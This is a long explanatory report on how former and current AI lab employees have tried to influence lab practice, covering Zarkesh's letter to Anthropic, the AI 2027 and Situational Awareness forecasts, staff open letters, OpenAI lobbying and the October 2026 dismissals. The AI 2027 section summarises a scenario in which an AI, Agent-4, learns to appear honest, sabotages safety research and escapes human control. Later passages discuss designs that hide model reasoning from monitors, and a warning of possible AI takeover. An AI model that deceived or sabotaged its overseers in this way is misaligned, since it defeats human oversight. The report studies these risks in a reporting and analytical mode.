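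Robinson's essay and Leike's thread together cast doubt on the idea that resignations change a lab's habits. Leike wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Nearly two and a half years later, Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports, left with much the same complaint. The company had gained a safety committee in the meantime, but by Robinson's account launches still set the pace.

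### Shaya Zarkesh's letter to Anthropic

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to work on training Claude to use computers. He wrote his letter after leaving and after hundreds of conversations with journalists, people in AI safety and staff at other labs. He dated it 26 November 2026 and updated it on 1 December.

He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Someone who thinks Anthropic is the lab most likely to do good can justify each step, because each keeps the company ahead. He was disturbed by how strong a case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

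He believes Anthropic has a motive to think badly of its competitors, because trusting OpenAI more would make it harder for Anthropic to defend its own speed. He says his own reasoning was motivated too, and that he didn't see how much until he had left.

Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with three "meaningful unilateral sacrifices": letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next big pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Moving researchers is close to what Leike had asked of OpenAI in 2024. Zarkesh's account of the move is good evidence that Anthropic changed how it builds models, because Zarkesh is a critic with first-hand knowledge of the company. But Anthropic made these changes before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused them.

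He next wants Anthropic to trust its rivals enough to agree on a way of pacing development. He praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses without assurance that competitors would do the same. Labs might use these figures to set a shared limit, for example by agreeing not to push the loss below a certain level until they had finished particular safety work.

He admits that the measure has weaknesses. Loss in pretraining is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do, because later training and safety filters also matter. OpenAI may favour the measure because it suits OpenAI's competitive position. Shared tests of alignment or capability would be closer to what people worry about, but labs find it increasingly hard to measure how models fail. He fears that Anthropic will have a reasonable objection to every possible mechanism and be unable to tell whether competition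 is behind its objections.

On 2 December, Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow parts of its next model's development. This is weak evidence of the letter's influence because the company had already begun to slow down. Publishing its own perplexity losses would be a more direct response, and outsiders could easily check it. However, OpenAI would deserve some of the credit, because it published first and put Anthropic under pressure to do the same.

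## Forecasts and scenarios by former employees

Shaya Zarkesh wrote to his former colleagues to ask for particular changes. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both left OpenAI in April 2024, wrote for a much wider audience. Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* two months after OpenAI dismissed him, and Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Both works forecast that AI would soon do much of the work of building better AI. People who believe this might want labs to slow down because the technology is dangerous, or to speed up so that a rival doesn't build it first.

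### Aschenbrenner's case for an American project

In the 165-page *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He compared OpenAI's GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released about four years later, to a smart high-school student. He then estimated what had gone into that improvement and argued that the same inputs were growing fast enough to produce another jump of the same size.

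Leopold Aschenbrenner measured growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. According to the abstract of a talk he gave in September 2024 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024), he thought computing power was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that more efficient algorithms added another half. Together, these amount to about tenfold growth each year, or 10,000-fold over four years.

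He also counted "unhobbling", his term for removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has, such as by turning a chatbot into an agent that can work through a task by itself. According to *Situational awareness summarized part 1*, he converted these harder-to-measure gains into the same unit and called the total "effective compute".

This makes the argument look more precise than it is. Anyone with the data can count chips, but there is no standard way to convert the change from chatbot to agent into an equivalent number of chips. Even an exact total would measure only what goes into a model. Aschenbrenner also had to assume that the next 10,000-fold increase would improve models as much as the last one, and comparing models with schoolchildren can't establish that.

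Aschenbrenner aimed his political argument at the US government more than at the labs. He argued that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China to preserve a liberal world order, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. He expected Washington to nationalise AGI research, partly to stop China stealing the results and partly to keep private companies from becoming more powerful than governments. On this view, people working on rules for AI companies were focusing on the wrong problem. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter, published the same month, wanted the labs to be more open, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted them to guard their secrets much better.

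A 2026 review of his predictions, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, marked one of them wrong. He had expected secret algorithms to give American labs a durable lead, but the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only about three to six months behind and cost far less to use. The review left AGI by 2027 and a formal government project by 2027 or 2028 open, because those dates had not passed. The mistake about America's lead also weakens his advice, because if Chinese labs can catch up in months, an American sprint gains only a few months of advantage and leaves both countries less time to make the technology safe.

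### The method of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025) follows a fictional lab called OpenBrain, going month by month for most of 2027. To write it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues extrapolated trends, ran about 25 tabletop exercises (in which people act out how events might unfold) and took comments from more than 100 readers. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again.

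The story is so detailed that it is very unlikely to come true in full. If a story has ten independent steps and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 percent. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be right, but that specific ones are worth working through even if they are unlikely. It is fairer to judge the scenario by whether events are moving in the predicted direction, and how fast, than by whether each scene has happened.

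The story depends on a quantity that Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the AI R&D progress multiplier. If the multiplier is 1.5, a lab with AI assistants improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without them. The table shows how the multiplier grows in *AI 2027*.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 times normal |
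| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as top experts at running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 times |

In March the company has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times faster than normal. Yet its research is only four times as fast, because research also involves choosing experiments and waiting for them to run. If, for example, coding takes up three-quarters of a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the other quarter still takes as long as before. The project then goes four times as fast, however many coders the company adds.

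OpenBrain gets past this limit by having Agent-3 build exercises that teach AI the other skills, such as judging which experiments are worth running. But algorithms account for only about half of AI progress in the scenario. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual speed, so making algorithmic progress ten times as fast makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

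The danger comes from how OpenBrain trains its models. Agent-4 learns to succeed at tasks and to look honest, because its trainers can't reliably tell honesty from a good imitation. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their research. They want to stop using it, but a Chinese company is two months behind, and the executives are reluctant to give up their lead.

The two endings start from that disagreement. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps going, reaches superintelligence in December 2027, and humans lose control. In the slowdown ending, humans remain in control, though a few people hold a great deal of power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first because they found it most plausible. They think slowing down is the better choice but don't recommend either ending as a plan.

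Employees who object play a large part in the story, though not an encouraging one. In May 2027, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some people who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers. In October, someone leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times anyway. The leak leads to congressional subpoenas and the creation of a joint committee of officials and executives. The committee hears the worried researchers' case for stopping but could still decide either way.

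### A simplified extrapolation

A short calculation shows which assumptions matter most in forecasts like these. It uses a measure from the research group METR: the length of task an AI can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Unlike the model behind *AI 2027*, it does not try to account for AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo and his co-authors cited METR's finding that task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

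If AI can complete 12-hour tasks today and a work year is 2,000 hours, a year-long task is about 167 times as long, or 7.4 doublings. With task length doubling every four months, AI would reach year-long tasks in about 30 months. If automating research required tasks of three work years, it would take another 1.6 doublings, or about six more months.

| Assumption | Time until AI can do a year-long task |
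|---|---|
| The length doubles every 4 months | 30 months |
| The length doubles every 7 months | 52 months |
| The first doubling takes 4 months, and each one after that takes 10 percent less time | 22 months |

Tripling the target changes the forecast date much less than changing the speed of growth does. Two people who agree about what AI can do today and what it would need to do can therefore disagree by several years about when it will do it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors assumed that the doublings would keep getting faster. They wrote that, if so, AI could by March 2027 succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take people years.

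### How the predictions have fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 the following February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. They concluded that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace on the quantitative measures. In July they added a note that raised the figure to about 75 percent, and in August the AI Futures Project put it between 70 and 90 percent. The table gives some of Lifland and Kokotajlo's gradings.

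| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A valuation of $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| The leading lab is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | A lead of two months at most among American labs |
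| China begins merging its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |

The grading is unusually open, but the forecasters graded their own predictions and chose how to combine the results. Counting all 15 predictions equally would have put the average pace at 75 percent in February instead of 65. They rejected that method because seven of the 15 were about computing power, and in this case their choice produced the less flattering figure.

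Part of the record is also ambiguous because of an error in a published graph. Lifland later found that the graph, which projected growth in the length of coding tasks, did not match the group's own model. Actual progress was slightly ahead of the model but only 66 percent as fast as the curve on the graph. The graph is the better standard for judging what the public was told in April 2025, because readers had no way of knowing it was wrong.

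The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When its members published, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates (the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving) were later. In July 2025 they pushed one forecast back by 18 months. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for an automated coder, defined as AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April he moved that median to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

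The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research team to arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down.

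The world could be behind the scenario in August and ahead of it in November because the August figure combined several measures, while the November one covered only how much AI speeds up research at a single company. The November figure is also very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall pace between 1.3 and 3 times normal, and at the bottom of that range AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2.

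The November estimate supported the group's scenario but was also a failure for its model. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4 percent. Readers could reasonably take the new dates more seriously because the evidence is better, but a model that had just rated the acceleration so unlikely doesn't deserve much confidence.

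### The main technical objections

Long tasks in a test may be much easier than long tasks at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the forecasts with figures OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. After adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards, he found that AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. By his calculation, the original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too high for tasks of this kind.

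Tests favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, but a researcher's real request may be ambiguous, depend on tools that break, or have no solution. Starting the simplified extrapolation at 16 minutes instead of 12 hours would increase the time AI needs to reach a year-long task from 30 months to about 51. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied, which would push the date back further.

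Kokotajlo and his co-authors have a partial reply. Naam acknowledges that they had warned of a gap between tests and real work. In August the group also stopped relying mainly on task length, partly because nobody knew what length would correspond to an automated coder. It now gives the most weight to how much faster AI makes software engineers. The change answers the objection that the old measure was poor, but it doesn't explain why AI would still fail at so many short tasks if it were about to replace a research team.

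METR's estimate has critics. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data was proprietary and could help competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration.

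Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about the dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thought the group was right to move its forecast earlier, but he put the chance of a fully automated researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He also asked why they had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months.

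In late November Kokotajlo debated the AI researcher Ege Erdil on a podcast. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more capable than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. They agreed that either probability is high enough for society to need a serious plan, so their disagreement over dates affects what they would do now less than one might expect.

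### How much came from inside

Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record before he had any inside information. In August 2021, the year before he joined OpenAI, he wrote a forecast that correctly anticipated $100 million training runs, broad American controls on chip exports, and models that reason step by step. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that *AI 2027* was the sequel to that forecast.

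Daniel Kokotajlo got practice at OpenAI, where he wrote detailed internal reports on how the race to AGI might unfold, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). But he was the only one of the five co-authors whose biography on the *AI 2027* site mentioned a job at OpenAI, and the scenario's growth rates came largely from published data, so outsiders could have drawn the same graphs. His experience probably contributed more to scenes such as the one where OpenBrain's managers expect people with doubts about safety to prove their case, because outsiders would have had to guess how such a meeting goes.

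Outsiders also made some of the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey of predictions for that year. Respondents expected the score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached 81 percent. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half, whereas *AI 2027* came close.

Recent data from inside the labs matters more, as a simple model published by the AI Futures Project in August illustrates. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made software engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

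Nobody outside the labs knows the starting figure. A METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because the keenest AI users had avoided taking part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 times in April 2026, but they may well have overstated the effect of their own company's tool. The same model gives about 33 months with a starting figure of 1.2, and 13 months with a starting figure of 4. A former employee who left in 2024 can't say which figure is right, because what he knew about his lab's research speed is out of date.

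The most influential inside evidence of 2026 came from visiting METR researchers, whom Anthropic allowed to see recent data. The company could also decide what they published. Kokotajlo can publish any forecast he likes, but he had to wait for METR's report to learn how fast the work was going.

### Readers, and what they did

*AI 2027* reached Vice President JD Vance, who told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In the scenario, Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe a company that makes the same argument shortly before it loses control of its AI. Vance evidently understood the problem, but the scenario did not persuade him that a pause was possible.

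The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also helped the scenario spread by recommending it as a way to notice important questions. He pointed out that nobody has a crystal ball, and his recommendation did not extend to the scenario's predicted date. The New York City Council invited Kokotajlo to its hearing in October 2026.

It is much harder to connect either forecast to a lab's decision. Dario Amodei mentioned neither among the reasons he gave in September 2026 for wanting a slower pace. In November he proposed speed limits aimed at AI taking over its own improvement, the step that *AI 2027* made vivid. But as head of Anthropic, he could see that process in his own company's data and wouldn't have needed a scenario to learn about it.

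Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. Anthropic announced a partial slowdown three weeks later, but it had already begun to slow down, and METR's report on the company's acceleration had come out before the group's update. That report may have alarmed both the forecasters and the company.

METR also seems to have prompted other people's reactions that month. Zvi describes the AI Futures Project's update as one of two prominent responses to METR's report. The other came from Paul Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation board member, who said an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. A forecast may still have prepared people for such evidence. Lifland and colleagues could announce that AI was five months ahead of schedule only because they had published a schedule, and a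 busy official can understand "five months ahead" more easily than a change in a research multiplier.

### Whether the forecasts fed a race

The charge that former employees encouraged a race with China fits Aschenbrenner much better than Kokotajlo. Aschenbrenner argued openly that America had to win. Officials who read him and decided to build superintelligence faster would be following his advice, although he also wanted them to protect it better. According to the scorecard, by mid-2026 the government had become more involved in AI for national security but had not launched the formal project he predicted.

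Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote a warning about racing, but a reader could take the wrong lesson from it. In the scenario, China steals a model in February 2027 and stays close behind for the rest of the year, so the executives who refuse to stop have a respectable argument. A politician who already fears China may remember the theft better than the ending. Vance's answer is consistent with that, but he may not have got the idea from the scenario. The United States had already restricted sales of AI chips to China in 2022, before either work appeared.

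The China chapter was also one of the scenario's clearest forecasting errors. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had seen no sign that Beijing had merged its AI companies or given them overwhelming priority for chips. A government that had sped up in 2025 to match a national Chinese effort would have been responding to something that had not happened. This is a drawback of detailed scenarios, because an official may act on a vivid guess years before anyone checks whether it was right.

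Kokotajlo's later work is harder to read that way. His group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040 and open data centres and training to inspection, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish news report. In November he and his colleagues argued that China could probably steal the method for training an automated researcher, and gave this as a reason to pause. If a rival can copy whatever America builds, building it sooner mostly brings the danger forward for both countries. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed in their debate that America should stop antagonising China if it will eventually need a treaty.

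The charge about investment is also stronger against Aschenbrenner. His introduction to *Situational Awareness* begins, "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI," which is how an investor describes an opportunity. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays. Anyone his forecast persuaded was a potential client and might also bid up the price of the fund's holdings.

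Whether such a fund speeds up AI depends on what it buys. If it buys existing shares from another investor, the company gets no new money, though a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later. If it buys newly issued shares, the company can spend the proceeds on chips. Either way, one fund was probably small compared with what Google and Meta were spending on AI.

The *AI 2027* team had a financial link to the labs as well. Jonas Vollmer, who worked with the AI Futures Project, was a venture capitalist at a firm that had invested early in Anthropic. A post on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander's blog, disclosed this and presented the investment as a successful forecast. The link gives readers a reason to be careful, but the scenario seems unlikely to have been meant to promote a lab, since it depicts a leading lab losing control of its product.

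By the time *AI 2027* appeared, investors had also heard its main claim from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all predicted AGI within about five years and had a greater commercial interest in saying so. A former employee could make that claim more believable, particularly one who had risked his equity, as Kokotajlo had. Aschenbrenner stands to lose money through his fund if AI advances much more slowly than he predicted. That is good evidence that he believes his forecast, but he also has a financial reason to want the boom to continue.

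## What staff have won and lost from inside

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo for people at OpenAI before he wrote for officials and investors. The memo got the board's attention and, by his account, was part of the reason he lost his job. The four questions about people who leave apply equally to staff who try to change a lab from inside.

### Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner thought OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its algorithms or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. By his account, reported in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and some company leaders, who mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident at OpenAI a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members. They pressed management about security,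 and he received his official warning.

The memo partly succeeded, because directors learned of a problem and raised it. No public record links any later improvement in OpenAI's security to the memo.

OpenAI dismissed him several months later over a different document, a set of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers. He says he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such drafts was normal at the time. The company reportedly objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He replied that OpenAI had already published a similar timetable when it announced a goal of solving alignment within four years. He says that before the dismissal, a lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

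According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for alleged leaks, after an internal investigation. It was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked about Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal.

Both accounts could be partly true. He may have broken a confidentiality rule that OpenAI rarely enforced, and OpenAI may have enforced it against him because the memo had annoyed people. Outsiders can't test this without knowing what happened to other employees who shared similar drafts, and OpenAI has never published that information.

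### What staff did with their power in November 2023

The lawyer also asked Aschenbrenner what he had been doing in November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to 80,000 Hours, most of the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, unless Altman came back, and he returned after several days of negotiation. Aschenbrenner was one of very few employees who did not sign the letter demanding Altman's return.

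Most of those who signed had probably seen little of the case against Altman. Ilya Sutskever, then a director, had put together 70 pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Greg Brockman should not be running the company. But he was afraid of Altman and sent them as disappearing messages, according to *OpenAI #16*, in which thezvi summarises a New Yorker investigation. The board's public statement gave no examples.

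Staff may have signed for several reasons, including loyalty to Altman, anger at an unexplained decision and concern for their shares, which would have lost much of their value if the researchers had left. The threat was also unusually easy to carry out, because they could have moved to Microsoft together and continued much the same work, whereas someone who threatens to resign over a dangerous launch usually has to leave alone.

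Altman's reinstatement as OpenAI's chief executive was the fastest large victory that lab staff have won, and it defeated the people trying to restrain him. It doesn't show that the staff opposed safety, since even Sutskever came to support his return. But a threat by most of a lab's employees will advance whatever most of them want, and only a small minority of OpenAI's employees worked on the risks of AGI.

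### A letter that the executives signed too

In July 2026 a much more cautious cause drew wide support. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing this work. An early copy lists 1,171 names. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reported a later total of 1,386.

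Jasmine Wang guessed that the signatories were 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab employees, which implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The figure depends on which companies count as frontier labs. The signatories include people from Meta and from Thinking Machines, a smaller lab, so the share at OpenAI or Anthropic could be well above or below 10 percent.

The letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi thought this was why so many people could sign it, since they did not have to agree on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. Their views clearly differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wanted everyone to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than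 good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The letter's signatories included Dario Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In early June, weeks before the letter came out, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter at once, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), while Meta declined to comment even though its chief scientist had signed.

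This makes the letter weak evidence that staff can overcome their management. Someone who signs alongside her chief executive risks very little, and a company gives up nothing by endorsing a request to the government. The letter also did not prompt OpenAI's first training pause after the break-in at Hugging Face. Altman said the breach itself had forced it.

The letter may have mattered more for relations among the staff. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought it would create "common knowledge": people would know what their colleagues thought, and know that their colleagues knew it too. A researcher who wants the industry to slow down might keep quiet because she assumes her manager would think her disloyal. If she sees that the chief scientist has signed, she can raise the subject at the next meeting, and so can everyone else who has read the list.

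It also gave executives a convenient word, "pacing", which thezvi praised for being distinct from older terms such as "pause" and "shutdown". Six weeks later Amodei borrowed the phrase for the title of his essay, in which he supported slower progress but rejected a halt. Chief executives can accept "pacing" more easily because it is vaguer than the older terms, but that also makes it harder for employees to hold them to it.

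### OpenAI's lobbying

Some OpenAI employees were uncomfortable with the size of political donations by Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife Anna. The couple gave $25 million to a group supporting Donald Trump and $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections). Leading the Future opposes rules that it thinks would unduly restrict or delay AI, and the Brockmans pledged it another $25 million for 2026. In February 2026 Brockman acknowledged the disagreement but defended the gifts, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*.

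At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs team, to clarify the company's links with the super PAC Leading the Future. One of them described the meeting to Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI published a post stating that it had never donated to a super PAC and that employees who took part in politics spoke only for themselves. One researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased that staff could show the post to people who worked in Congress.

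They had won a public statement, but it left out that Lehane had advised on the group's creation. In May the head of an affiliated organisation had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders, and he later said that the corporate funders "all have a say". A spokesperson for Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had ever funded it or its affiliates, and OpenAI said Lehane was no longer involved.

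Some employees then donated their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who favour stricter safety rules. Seven current employees had given more than $215,000 by mid-July, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Brockman's first donation was more than a hundred times as large, but the gifts showed that some of his own researchers were prepared to oppose him publicly.

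At the end of September the New York Times reported that Brockman would not make the second donation. In an internal message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, he wrote that the group "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction "for people here". Leaked Slack messages show that staff had been angry about it and warned management that researchers might leave for rivals such as Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ*, an Arabic report based on Semafor's account.

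This is the best-documented success for inside persuasion in 2026. Staff objected to the donations, the donor stopped giving, and he named their reaction as a reason in a message written for colleagues. There was outside pressure too. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, credited the progressives who had tried to make the group's money toxic to Democrats, and some users had threatened to cancel ChatGPT over Brockman's support for Trump. The elections were only about five weeks away, so a second donation would have had less time to influence them.

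Staff ended one executive's support for Leading the Future, but the group could manage without his money. It kept the first $25 million, and in October it was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm had given it a combined $50 million.

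Researchers and other employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers (Curi 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). The company had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but more recently it had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

The evidence here is weaker than for the donation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company welcomed internal debate, but that its positions were ultimately driven by "what we're seeing in our own technology" and by how fast capabilities were advancing. This does not rule out staff influence, because executives learn what the technology can do largely from researchers. Someone who reports an alarming test result and says the company should support a bill is providing technical evidence and applying pressure at the same time.

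Curi also cautions that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to closer scrutiny of safety incidents. Once companies saw some regulation as inevitable, they had a reason to help write it. Backing a bill at the last minute fits that explanation, since a company may simply want to be on the winning side. An unnamed source close to the Trump administration, however, blamed the researchers, saying they had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. The source had no wish to flatter the researchers, so the complaint is more believable than their own claims, but someone frustrated by the company's changes of position might also exaggerate the researchers' role in them.

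OpenAI listens to its researchers because it needs them and they are scarce. One of its investors told Curi that AI chief executives have to embrace regulation to keep the best people. But employees can object only to plans they know about. Anthropic's federal bill became public through a leak, and Wiblin complains that the company had promoted it so privately that even insiders would have found it very hard to object.

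### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, the day after the news about Brockman's donation, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had argued inside the company about how much outsiders should see and whether people would still be able to follow a model's reasoning.

In the summer of 2026, some lab employees discussed new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning for people to check. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one, which Balesni says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

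Korbak was working on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He told colleagues he was worried that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

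On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt. A week later, the company dismissed the three in separate meetings held at the same hour.

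The table gives the reasons each person says they heard, based on their own posts and later interviews. The Indian Express (2026) reproduces Korbak's post and describes Balesni's, and Financial Express gives the fullest version of Wang's explanation.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong |
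| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and using disappearing messages | He kept his managers informed and never shared confidential information |
| Jasmine Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and did not remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

On 8 October the fired safety researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being The Information's source and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers keep talking openly with outside safety experts. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety groups.

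OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also claimed to have found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe it. It said that it was committed to embedding outside assessors and agreed that preserving monitorability needed a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

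Balesni gave a different account, writing that the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Later reporting explained how the investigation started but not how it reached its conclusion. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's email access in itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang had done wrong. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

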